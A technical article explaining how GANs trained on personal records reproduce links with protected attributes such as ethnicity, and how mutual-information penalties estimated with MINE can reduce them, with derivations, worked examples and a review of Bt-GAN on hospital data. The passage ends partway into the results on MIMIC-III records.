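# Using mutual-information penalties to stop a GAN's outputs from encoding protected attributes

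## Protected attributes, GANs and mutual information

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces artificial data resembling a set of real examples. GANs are best known for producing images, but they can also produce tables in which each row describes a person, such as a patient or a loan applicant. Hospitals are particularly interested in synthetic tables because privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union limit what they can do with real ones.

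A GAN trained on records of people reproduces the links between protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, and everything else in the data. If a lender approved men more often than women, the synthetic loan records will show the same pattern. One remedy is to add a penalty to the GAN's training objective, based on an estimate of the mutual information between the synthetic records and the protected attribute. Mutual information measures how much the records reveal about the attribute, and training pushes the estimate towards zero.

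S is the protected attribute and W is one generated record, made up of features X (age, occupation, diagnosis codes) and an outcome label Y, such as whether a lender approved a loan.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design, which consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a record. The discriminator D takes a record x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one objective, the minimax loss:

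min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real records and the second is over generated ones. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the sum and adjusting G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, because early in training, when the fakes are obvious, the original term gives G too weak a signal to learn from.

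"Generative Adversarial Nets" also derives the optimum of this process. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the real distribution and p_g the generated one. Substituting this into the loss gives a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the loss has a single optimum, at which the generator matches the data perfectly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step.

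A generator that perfectly matches the training data reproduces the joint distribution of all the columns, including every correlation between the protected attribute S and the rest. Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues (2024), in *Bt-GAN*, a GAN for synthetic health records, call such a generator "bias-preserving". Removing any of those correlations moves the generator away from the optimum of the original loss, so the method loses some fidelity.

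### When the copy exaggerates

Real GANs fall short of the ideal, sometimes in ways that strengthen the correlations. In *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*, Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) studied conditional GANs, in which the generator receives a label along with the noise and the discriminator judges the sample and label as a pair. They trained these models on three image collections in which the label is correlated with another attribute: CelebA (celebrity faces, mostly female when the label is "blond"), Colored MNIST (handwritten digits whose colour mostly follows the label) and Waterbirds (birds that mostly appear against their usual background). They then used a classifier to count how often the rarer combination appeared in the generated images.

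| Rarer combination | Share in real data, by annotation | Share in real data, by classifier | Share in generated data, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male among blond faces | 5.72% | 5.85% | 3.97% |
| Eyeglasses among blond faces | 1.66% | 1.85% | 0.88% |
| Rarer colour among digits | 20.00% | 20.00% | 0.16% |
| Rarer background, waterbirds | 5.03% | 8.72% | 5.52% |
| Rarer background, landbirds | 5.00% | 8.96% | 4.69% |

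The minority almost disappears from the generated digits and shrinks by a third to a half in the generated faces. The evidence from the birds is weaker because the classifier overcounts the rare backgrounds in real photographs by almost four points, and the apparent drop depends on assuming that it overcounts them equally in generated ones. All three datasets consist of images, so the size of the effect could be quite different in tables of personal records.

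Nam and colleagues call the problem "spurious causality" because switching the label to "blond" while keeping the noise fixed also shifts the sex of the generated faces, as if hair colour caused sex.

### Protected attributes and proxies

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a text for Stanford's MS&E 125 course, defines a protected attribute as one on which the law forbids discrimination in decision-making. In the United States, these attributes include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the list varies by statute. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely, for any characteristic that outcomes are not supposed to depend on.

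In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness", the practice of deleting the S column before training, because someone can usually work out S from other features. A feature that reveals S, even partly, is a proxy.

Many weak proxies can be strong in combination. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains hundreds of similar clues. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. The best guess from one feature identifies a person's group 54% of the time, and the best guess from a hundred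 features does so 84% of the time.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that deleting the protected attribute is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, but they found that models without it often had smaller disparities at almost the same accuracy. Their main case is logistic regression, which handles group membership by adding one fixed amount to every member's score. Near the decision threshold, that amount can turn a modest difference between groups into a larger difference in decisions. Deleting S doesn't help much with a GAN, though, because the generator still copies the proxies and their links to the outcome.

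### Unwanted correlations and spurious ones

Papers on fair data generation often describe their target as "spurious correlations", as Ramachandranpillai and colleagues do. In statistics, a correlation is spurious only if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable that affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal sense. Eighty called a correlation spurious because relying on it could do harm.

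A correlation can be harmful without being spurious. Bell and Wang point out that most nurses are women and that online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups. Both facts are stable, yet an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman reinforces a stereotype, and a toxicity filter that has learned to associate minority groups with abuse will flag harmless posts that contain the word "gay". Whether to keep such a correlation depends on what the data are for, so it can't be decided by a statistical test.

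Mutual information measures dependence regardless of its cause or whether it is harmful. In a hospital table, the link between sex and pregnancy counts towards I(W;S) in the same way as a link between sex and undertreated pain. Some designs therefore penalise only the dependence that remains after conditioning on legitimate factors.

### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires the favourable outcome to be equally common in every group:

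P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1)

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Hardt and colleagues object to parity as a standard for two reasons. First, a firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, provided the percentages match. Second, when the rate of the true outcome differs between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. They propose equalized odds instead, under which a prediction may depend on S only through the true outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

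Equalized odds compares predictions with true outcomes. A generated record has no true outcome, because the generator produces its Y together with X. Demographic parity compares only outcome and group, so it is easier to apply to synthetic data. Equalized odds becomes relevant once someone trains a model on that data and uses the model on real people.

### Mutual information

Let p(w,s) be the joint distribution, which gives how often record w occurs together with attribute value s. The marginals p(w) and p(s) give how often each occurs overall. If W and S were independent, the joint distribution would equal the product of the marginals. Mutual information measures the departure from that product:

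I(W;S) = Σ p(w,s) · log [ p(w,s) / (p(w) p(s)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of w and s, and an integral replaces it for continuous features. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the marginals. It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when W and S are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

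Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information detects dependence of any shape. If one group's working hours are all near 35 a week while another's are split evenly between 20 and 50, the averages agree and the correlation with group is zero, but the hours still reveal the group. Mutual information can also detect dependence that appears only when variables are combined. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) discuss the exclusive-or relationship, in which none of three variables predicts another but any two together determine the third. Two columns of a table could each be independent of S but jointly reveal it, so checking the columns one at a time would miss the problem.

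Zero mutual information is equivalent to statistical parity. If I(Y;S) = 0, then p(y,s) = p(y)p(s), and dividing by p(s) gives p(y|s) = p(y). Every group then has the same outcome rate as the population, which is statistical parity, and the steps also work in reverse. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, write parity as this factorisation, and *InfoFair* (2021) states the equivalence as a lemma. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) relaxes the condition by replacing zero with a small allowance ε, and shows that this can increase utility.

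Mutual information also has an upper limit. I(W;S) equals H(S) − H(S|W), where the entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about S before anyone sees the record and H(S|W) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Because H(S|W) cannot be negative, I(W;S) cannot exceed H(S), which is 0.693 nats for two equal groups but only 0.325 nats for a 90/10 split.

### A worked example

Take two equal groups, A and B, with favourable-outcome rates of 30% and 11%. The overall rate is 20.5%.

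| Group and outcome | Actual share | Share if independent | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 0.150 | 0.1025 | +0.0571 |
| A, unfavourable | 0.350 | 0.3975 | −0.0445 |
| B, favourable | 0.055 | 0.1025 | −0.0342 |
| B, unfavourable | 0.445 | 0.3975 | +0.0502 |

The contributions add up to about 0.029 nats, or 4% of the ceiling. Yet the parity gap is 19 points, and group B's rate is little more than a third of group A's, far below the rough threshold set by the "80% rule" in US discrimination law. A small amount of mutual information can therefore correspond to a serious disparity.

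This is because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts it to about a quarter. Mutual information also depends on the base rate. Rates of 10% and 0% differ by only 10 points but give 0.036 nats, more than the example above. Mutual information is zero exactly when the parity gap is zero, but otherwise the two measures can rank two datasets in opposite orders.

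### From records to decisions

If a prediction Ŷ is computed from W alone, then I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(W;S) by the data-processing inequality. Once W is known, Ŷ adds no information about S, so W and Ŷ together carry exactly as much information about S as W does, and Ŷ alone cannot carry more than the pair. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) applies this to the zero case, where a representation is independent of S and so is every prediction computed from it. The guarantee covers predictions made on the generated records. It does not cover a model trained on W and then applied to real people, because that model takes real features as input, including proxies for S.

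Gupta and colleagues observe that the inequality alone does not limit the parity gap, because it only compares two amounts of information. When S has two values, I(W;S) is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of records. If those distributions are close, no decision rule acting on the records can favour one group by much. Their theorem quantifies this with a lower bound on I(W;S) that strictly increases with the parity gap, so capping the mutual information also caps the gap.

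The cap is loose. For two equal groups and mutual information of 0.029 nats, their formula guarantees only that the gap stays below about 48 points. The proof bounds the gap by the full summed difference between the two distributions, when half that sum would suffice. A direct calculation gives a worst case of 24 points, at rates of about 62% and 38%. By the same calculation, ruling out any gap above 5 points requires mutual information of no more than about 0.00125 nats.

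Mutual information between a binary protected attribute and a single yes-or-no outcome can be computed from four counts. A record with dozens of columns has more possible values than any dataset has rows, so the penalty has to rely on an estimate, such as one from a neural network trained to produce it (Mutual Information Neural Estimation, or MINE). To certify that outcome rates differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points, that estimate would have to be accurate to around a thousandth of a nat.

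## How a neural network estimates mutual information

Counting combinations fails for whole records because nearly every row is unique, so each record appears with only one value of S. The counts then make the record appear to determine S completely. For two equally sized groups, the estimate is the maximum, 0.693 nats, even if W and S are independent.

Older estimators get around this by pooling similar records. Binning sorts them into coarse cells, while the Kraskov estimator uses the distance from each data point to its nearest neighbours to infer how densely the data lie around it. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, argue that such methods typically scale poorly with sample size or dimension. Their alternative, MINE, trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of record and attribute from pairs in which the attribute belongs to someone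 else, instead of modelling the distributions.

If W and S are independent, shuffling the attributes among the records doesn't change the distribution of pairs, so no network can tell the original pairs from the shuffled ones. The more a record reveals about S, the easier it is to tell them apart. MINE uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound to convert the network's success at this task into an estimate of mutual information in nats.

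### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Let T(w,s) be any function that gives a score to a record and an attribute value. Write E_joint for an average over real pairs and E_product for an average over pairs in which w and s come independently from their marginals. Then:

I(W;S) ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_product[exp T]

Belghazi and colleagues give a short proof. Use the scores to reweight the independent pairs, which produces a new distribution:

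g(w,s) = p(w) p(s) · exp T(w,s) / Z, where Z = E_product[exp T]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now divide both sides by p(w)p(s) and take logarithms:

log [ g(w,s) / (p(w) p(s)) ] = T(w,s) − log Z

Averaged over real pairs, the right-hand side is exactly the Donsker–Varadhan expression. Mutual information is the same average with the true joint distribution p(w,s) in place of g(w,s). Subtracting one from the other leaves:

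I(W;S) − (E_joint[T] − log Z) = E_joint[ log ( p(w,s) / g(w,s) ) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from g, which is never negative, so the bound holds for every T. The divergence is zero only when g equals the joint distribution, which requires:

T(w,s) = log [ p(w,s) / (p(w) p(s)) ] + c

Adding any constant c to T adds c to both the average score and the logarithm, and the two cancel. The estimate is therefore exact when T is the log density ratio plus a constant, and too low for any other T.

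### The same data with weaker scores

Suppose each record contains only the outcome, and the two equal groups have favourable-outcome rates of 30% and 11%. The optimal score for each combination of group and outcome is then the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its share under independence.

| Group and outcome | Actual share | Share if independent | Optimal T | Half of optimal T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
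| A, favourable | 0.150 | 0.1025 | +0.381 | +0.190 |
| A, unfavourable | 0.350 | 0.3975 | −0.127 | −0.064 |
| B, favourable | 0.055 | 0.1025 | −0.623 | −0.311 |
| B, unfavourable | 0.445 | 0.3975 | +0.113 | +0.056 |

The optimal scores average 0.0286 when weighted by the actual shares. Their exponentials average exactly 1 when weighted by the independent shares, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The bound is therefore 0.0286 − 0, or about 0.029 nats, which is the true mutual information.

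Halving every score lowers the average over real pairs to 0.0143. The exponentials now average 0.9927, whose logarithm is −0.0074, and subtracting that gives an estimate of 0.0217 nats, down from 0.029, although the data are the same. Someone who trusted the lower figure and knew the overall outcome rate would infer a parity gap of about 17 points, when the real gap is 19.

Scores that are too strong also lower the estimate. Doubling the optimal scores gives an estimate of only 0.003 nats, so the estimate from a badly overconfident network can miss almost all of the dependence.

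### Training the statistics network

In MINE, T is a neural network that takes a record and an attribute value and outputs one unrestricted number. Belghazi and colleagues call it the statistics network. Since every T gives a lower bound, training consists of searching for the T that makes the bound as large as possible:

1. Draw a batch of pairs (w,s) from the data.
2. Copy the batch and shuffle the s values in the copy, leaving the records in place. The shuffled pairs stand in for draws from the product of the marginals.
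3. Score every pair in both versions. The estimate is the average score of the intact pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of exp T over the shuffled ones.
4. Adjust the weights of T by gradient ascent, in the direction that raises the estimate.
5. Repeat with new batches until the estimate stops rising.

With two equal groups, shuffling leaves about half the records with the same attribute value as before. This is expected, because independent draws would also match the original value half the time.

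The method has changed little since 2018. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a benchmark of information measures for forecasting, uses an open-source version that shuffles one variable within the batch and trains for 500 iterations per estimate.

### Why the gradients are biased

Ordinary neural-network training relies on the fact that a gradient computed from a small batch is correct on average. This fails for MINE because of the logarithm. Differentiating the estimate with respect to the network's weights gives:

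average of ∇T over intact pairs − (average of exp(T)·∇T over shuffled pairs) / (average of exp T over shuffled pairs)

The ratio of the two averages is biased, even though each average is right in expectation. Suppose the denominator should be 1, but half the batches give 0.5 and the other half give 1.5. Dividing by these values multiplies the numerator by 2 or 0.67, which averages to 1.33 instead of 1.

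Belghazi and colleagues steady the denominator by replacing it with an exponential moving average, which blends the current batch's value with those of earlier batches, giving older ones progressively less weight. When the learning rate is small, T barely changes from one batch to the next, so the older values remain relevant and the bias can be made as small as desired. Some bias remains at practical learning rates, and *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025), a physics paper that uses MINE, describes a residual bias in the gradient's direction.

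The moving average corrects the training of T, but not the estimate that MINE reports if it is computed from small batches. In the example above, the logarithm of the denominator averages −0.14 when it should be zero, so the estimate is 0.14 nats too high. An imperfect T has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. The Donsker–Varadhan guarantee applies to exact averages, but in practice only samples are available. This is why Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe minibatch MINE estimates as "neither an upper or lower bound".

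### MINE-f, a looser bound without the logarithm

Belghazi and colleagues also tested a variant called MINE-f, which drops the logarithm:

I(W;S) ≥ E_joint[T] − E_product[exp(T − 1)]

MINE-f's minibatch gradients are unbiased, so it needs no moving average, but its bound is looser. For any given T, the MINE-f value is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan value, because x/e is at least log x for all positive x.

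MINE-f also fixes the constant in T, so the optimal score is exactly 1 plus the log density ratio, and the network has to learn that offset. In the worked example, the MINE estimate from the scores in the "Optimal T" column is 0.029 nats. The MINE-f estimate from the same scores is −0.34 nats because they lack the extra 1. Adding 1 to each score raises the MINE-f estimate to 0.029 nats.

Poole and colleagues derive both methods from a single inequality. For any positive number a, log x is at most x/a + log a − 1. Replacing the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan bound with this expression gives a family of valid lower bounds. Setting a to the constant e gives MINE-f, and setting it to the moving average gives a bound whose gradient is exactly MINE's corrected gradient. This gives the correction a firmer basis than its inventors did, because the corrected gradient, though slightly biased for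 the Donsker–Varadhan bound, is unbiased for a somewhat looser one. Poole and colleagues recommend also reporting the looser bound's value, since it remains a lower bound on average when computed from samples.

MINE's free constant also causes a practical problem. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, trained MINE and MINE-f on a toy problem with a known answer. With batches of 100, MINE's estimate settled, but the average score and the logarithm that offsets it kept drifting up or down together, which did not happen with MINE-f. With batches of 32, both estimates diverged, and MINE-f's network outputs exploded. Choi and Lee added a term that penalises the logarithm's deviation from a fixed value, which stopped the drift and the explosions in their tests.

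### What the theorems guarantee

Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE is strongly consistent, meaning that for any margin of error, there is a statistics network and a sample size beyond which the estimate stays within that margin of the true mutual information with probability one.

The proof shows that a large enough network can approximate the log density ratio as closely as desired, and that with enough samples the averages converge for every setting of the network's weights at once. It assumes that the data and the weights lie in bounded regions and that the variables have continuous densities. A yes-or-no attribute has no such density, so the published proof doesn't cover tables with categorical columns. The result probably extends to them, because the approximation step doesn't appear to depend on continuous densities.

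A second theorem gives a sample size. Suppose the scores always lie between −M and M, the network has d weights whose overall size is at most K, and changing the weights by some amount changes the scores by at most L times as much. Then the estimate is within ε of the best value that the network could reach, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the number of samples n satisfies:

n ≥ 2M² · [ d·log(16KL√d / ε) + 2dM + log(2/δ) ] / ε²

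*Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (Lin, Sur and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to calculate that a network with 10,000 weights, M = 1, K = 0.1 and L = 1 needs 18,756,256 samples for an accuracy of 0.1 nats at 95% confidence. For 0.001 nats, roughly the accuracy needed to certify a 5-point parity gap, the same formula gives about 280 billion samples.

The formula may understate how many samples are needed. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one. For scores between −M and M, the proof's exponent is sixteen times larger than the inequality allows. However, Lin and colleagues regard guarantees of this kind as far too pessimistic in practice, because large networks often generalise well from much less data. They also note that a GAN can generate millions of samples. This helps with a fairness penalty, which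 concerns generated records and can use new ones for every batch.

A large network trained on a fixed dataset can overfit by memorising which value of S goes with each row. The estimate then climbs towards 0.693 nats even when the data are independent, just as it does with counting. Lin and colleagues split the data, train T on one part and compute the estimate on the other. Because T can't adapt to the held-out pairs, 10,742 of them are enough to estimate the bound for that particular T to the same 0.1-nat accuracy, but T itself may not be close to optimal.

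The estimate has sampling noise even when T is perfect. In the 30% and 11% example, with optimal scores and independently drawn pairs, the estimate from a batch of 100 has a calculated standard deviation of 0.033 nats, which is larger than the 0.029 nats being measured. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 nats takes about 110,000 pairs. Song and Ermon (2019) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

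Consistency alone does not establish how fast the error shrinks as the network grows. Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021) later derived a rate for networks with one hidden layer in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*. With k neurons and n samples, the total error is of order 1/√k + 1/√n, provided the data lie in a bounded region and the log density ratio is smooth enough.

All of these results concern the best weights in the network, which gradient ascent may not find. In *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, Foss and Lamperski (2025) point out that the search for weights is non-convex, so it can stall at a poor solution, and that the gradients are biased. They prove an error bound for a practical training algorithm, but only for a simplified network. The hidden layer has fixed random weights, which makes the remaining problem convex,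 and the algorithm uses a running average to estimate the denominator of the gradient. With m neurons and N training steps, the error is of order 1/√m + 1/∛N. The constants depend on how smooth the log density ratio is, which is usually unknown. No comparable guarantee covers the deeper networks used with MINE, so a low estimate could come from weak dependence or from a search that stopped too soon.

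### How MINE performed in tests

Belghazi and colleagues first tested MINE on Gaussian variables, whose mutual information can be calculated exactly. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have mutual information −½ log(1 − ρ²), and the total for several independent pairs is the sum over the pairs. They varied ρ between −1 and 1 and compared MINE, MINE-f and the Kraskov estimator.

For two jointly Gaussian variables with one dimension each, the MINE and Kraskov estimates were both almost indistinguishable from the true mutual information. When each variable had 20 dimensions, MINE was markedly more accurate than Kraskov. It also gave tighter estimates than MINE-f, as the theory predicts.

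Another test checked whether MINE could handle nonlinear relationships. One variable was a linear, cubic or sine function of the other, plus noise. The estimates depended on the amount of noise and hardly at all on the function.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared estimators on many kinds of data in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They found that correlated Gaussians were the easiest of their synthetic distributions and that no method performed best on all the data. Nearest-neighbour estimators such as Kraskov's did better than MINE in low dimensions and needed far less computation, but they were too slow for raw images.

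Their image experiments are more relevant to records with many columns. They paired images of handwritten digits so that the two images shared a known amount of information about which digit they showed. When the true mutual information was zero, MINE's error was 0.00 nats. When it was 0.5 nats, the error was 0.24 for MINE and 0.41 for MINE-f. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, MINE failed completely with raw pixels. After another network compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE's error at 0.5 nats was 0.01.

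MINE can therefore miss much of the dependence when the relevant signal is hidden in a complicated input, and finding the signal is a separate task from measuring it. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) similarly concludes that neural estimates can be reliable when a few underlying factors account for the dependence. Tables of personal records may well fit this description, with S linked to occupation, income and a few other features, but a test on images can't show whether they do. Foresti and colleagues also found that estimators like MINE stay accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true information is low. That is encouraging for a yes-or-no attribute, but they report errors to two decimal places, which is too coarse to check accuracy at a thousandth of a nat.

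### Passing the estimate to a generator

Because T is a neural network, the estimate has a gradient with respect to both the records and T's weights. If a generator G produced the records, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to G's weights, so the estimate can be a term in G's loss. This requires records that vary smoothly with G's weights. Numerical columns do, but a categorical column needs a smooth substitute during training, such as a set of probabilities instead of a single category.

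Belghazi and colleagues used this to raise mutual information. Their target was mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of output and ignores the rest of the data. The natural cure is to reward the generator for varied output, meaning high entropy, but entropy is hard to compute. They instead split the generator's random input into noise and a code c, and rewarded mutual information between the output and the code:

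maximise over G: E[log D(G(noise, c))] + β · I(G(noise, c); c)

Here β sets the strength of the reward. If different codes have to lead to recognisably different outputs, the generator can't keep producing the same few.

"Mutual Information Neural Estimation" tested this reward on Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. It used a classifier to count the combinations that appeared in 26,000 generated images. DCGAN, a standard GAN for images, produced 99. The GAN with MINE produced all 1,000, as did PacGAN, a rival method that shows the discriminator several samples at once and does not estimate mutual information.

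Since mutual information with a continuous code has no upper limit, its gradient can overwhelm the discriminator's, and the generator then no longer learns to produce realistic output. Belghazi and colleagues prevent this with adaptive gradient clipping, which shrinks the mutual information gradient to the size of the discriminator's whenever it is larger, without changing its direction.

A fairness penalty replaces the code with the protected attribute and reverses the sign, so that the generator lowers the estimate. The generator learns to produce records that score lower with their own attribute value and higher with the value paired with them in the shuffle. For example, a generated record for a woman loses the details that made "female" score higher than "male".

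Reversing the sign also makes the two networks compete. When the goal is to raise mutual information, the generator and T both push the estimate up, so a high value is good evidence of real dependence, apart from sampling error. Under a penalty, T pushes the estimate up while the generator pushes it down, much as a GAN's discriminator and generator work against each other. The generator can lower the estimate by removing information about S, or by moving the records to where T's scores are poor, which has the same effect as halving the scores did. T has to keep retraining as the records change, or the penalty will be based on a distribution the generator no longer produces. Bt-GAN, the GAN for synthetic health records, includes such a penalty in its generator's loss.

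## The case for penalising mutual information in the generator

Researchers who favour this penalty argue that it can act on non-linear links that a penalty on correlations would miss, because mutual information covers every form of dependence. They also argue that the statistics network can train until its estimate stops rising before each update of the main model, so the main model always works from a current estimate.

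### A penalty on a classifier's features

Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, made both arguments for classifiers. They wanted a neural network to learn a task without relying on an attribute C that happened to be linked to the answer in the training data. If Z stands for the features that the network extracts from its input, their loss is:

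task loss + λ · I(Z;C)

MINE's statistics network trains for K steps on the current features before each classifier update (K was 80 in one experiment and 40 in another). The classifier then takes one step to lower both the task loss and the mutual-information estimate.

The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to recover C from the features while the main network learns to prevent it. Ragonesi and colleagues argue that the second classifier must not become too accurate, because its gradients then shrink almost to zero and the main network stops learning from them. They say MINE avoids the need to balance the two networks because the main network minimises the information that the estimator measures, instead of being trained to make the estimator fail. Even so, the estimator is trained to raise the mutual-information estimate and the main network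 to lower it.

In the first test, the colour of a handwritten digit depended on which digit it was during training but was random at test time. When the link between colour and digit was tightest, test accuracy was 47.6% without the penalty and 86.4% with it, compared with a published 81.8% for an adversarial method. When the link was loosest, accuracy was 87.0% without the penalty, 98.2% with it and 95.5% for the adversarial method. The penalty's lead over the adversarial method is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs (5.2 points) when the link is tightest, but larger than the standard deviation in each of the other six cases.

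The advantage disappeared on photographs of faces. The network learned to predict sex from 2,000 images in which the women were 30 or younger and the men were over 40. On images with the opposite pattern, it scored 68.4% and the adversarial method scored 68.0%. With the training and test sets swapped, the scores were 63.1% and 64.2%.

A third experiment tested fairness directly, using 1,000 German credit records. The network predicted whether a customer was a good risk, with age (above or below 25) as the attribute to remove. Accuracy was 72%, and the true positive rates of the two age groups differed by 5 points. A method that directly optimises for fairness had the same gap and 73% accuracy. The test set had only 300 customers and the gap's standard deviation was also 5 points, so this is weak evidence either way.

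Ragonesi and colleagues found that MINE trained more easily when the attribute was discrete, the features had few dimensions and the batches were large. A protected attribute such as sex is discrete, but a whole patient record has many dimensions. They also found that training became less stable as λ rose, so they recommend the highest λ at which the model still fits the data and the mutual-information estimate still falls.

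Each photograph in these experiments came with a known attribute, so the statistics network had real pairs to learn from. A generated record doesn't describe a real person, so the designer has to decide which attribute value to pair with it.

### Random pairs in a privacy defence

Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, put an information penalty in a GAN for a different purpose, to defend against attacks that try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Their model, MIMGAN, penalises the mutual information between generated samples and training records. It uses a simpler bound than MINE, in which an extra network takes a generated sample and predicts a Gaussian distribution for a training record. The generator learns to make those predictions worse.

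A generated sample has no corresponding training record, so MIMGAN pairs each sample with a random one. Within a training run, these pairs are independent whatever the generator does, so their true mutual information is always zero. The best possible predictor would therefore ignore the generated sample and give the generator no gradient. Shateri and colleagues report that MIMGAN and a companion method can reduce attackers' accuracy to that of random guessing with little loss of quality. If the penalty contributes to this result, it must do so through the predictor's errors, because the pairs share no information for it to remove.

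### The three stages of Bt-GAN

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues designed Bt-GAN (bias-transforming GAN) to remove the links between ethnicity and the rest of the record and to keep every subgroup of patients at its real share of the data.

**Pretraining.** Hospital tables often lack outcome labels for some patients, so Bt-GAN starts from Triple-GAN, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed for partly labelled data. A classifier C supplies labels for real records, a generator G produces features to match a given label y, and a discriminator D judges whether a record and its label come from the real data. The loss is:

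L_GAN = E_real[log D(x,y)] + ½ E_C[log(1 − D(x,y))] + ½ E_G[log(1 − D(G(y,z),y))] + L_CE

The three averages are over real pairs, real records labelled by C, and generated records. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled records. Training adjusts D to raise the total, and C and G to lower it.

During this stage, Bt-GAN also scores how well the generator represents each subgroup. It divides the subgroup's odds in the synthetic data by its odds in the real data, then takes the natural logarithm of the result. A group that makes up 20% of real patients but 10% of synthetic ones scores −0.81.

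**Fine-tuning.** The pretrained generator then trains on a new loss:

L = L_GAN + α · Î(W;S)

Here Î(W;S) is the MINE estimate. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues call this "unlearning", which elsewhere often means removing the influence of particular training records. In Bt-GAN it means only that further training with the penalty weakens correlations the generator learned earlier.

They give no step-by-step algorithm, but the procedures of Li and colleagues and Ragonesi and colleagues suggest this order:

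1. Train the statistics network T on current generated records until the estimate stops rising.
2. Update D.
3. Update C.
4. Update G on its part of the GAN loss plus α times the estimate.

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues say that T can train to convergence "in every epoch", meaning every pass through the data. With their batch size of 1,024, an epoch on the hospital data contains about 35 batches, so the generator may change many times between full retrainings of T. T is also a tiny network, with layers of 8, 8 and 2 units, and could miss dependence spread over many columns.

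During fine-tuning, the subgroup scores also determine how often each real record appears in a training batch, so that the generator trains on more records from the groups it under-represented. *Bt-GAN* adapts this scheme from *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021). The published formula can't be right as it stands. It divides each score by the sum of all scores to get a probability, but under-represented groups have negative scores and over-represented groups have positive ones, so some of the probabilities would be negative. The code presumably reverses or rescales the scores.

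Showing the generator extra examples of rare groups skews its output, so a final rejection sampling step discards some of the generated records. This step uses the discriminator from pretraining to estimate p_data/p_g, the ratio of a record's probability in the real data to its probability under the generator, and keeps each record with probability proportional to that ratio.

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues chose α = 0.5 after comparing the accuracy of mortality predictions at different settings. The penalty was off at α = 0, and accuracy dropped severely at α = 1. The comparison plots only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much each setting improved fairness.

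### Results on hospital records

The main experiments used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The protected attribute was ethnicity, and of the 33,798 patients in the cohort, 71% were White and 8% Black. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues advise against equalising outcomes by age, because doing so could lead to unnecessary treatment.

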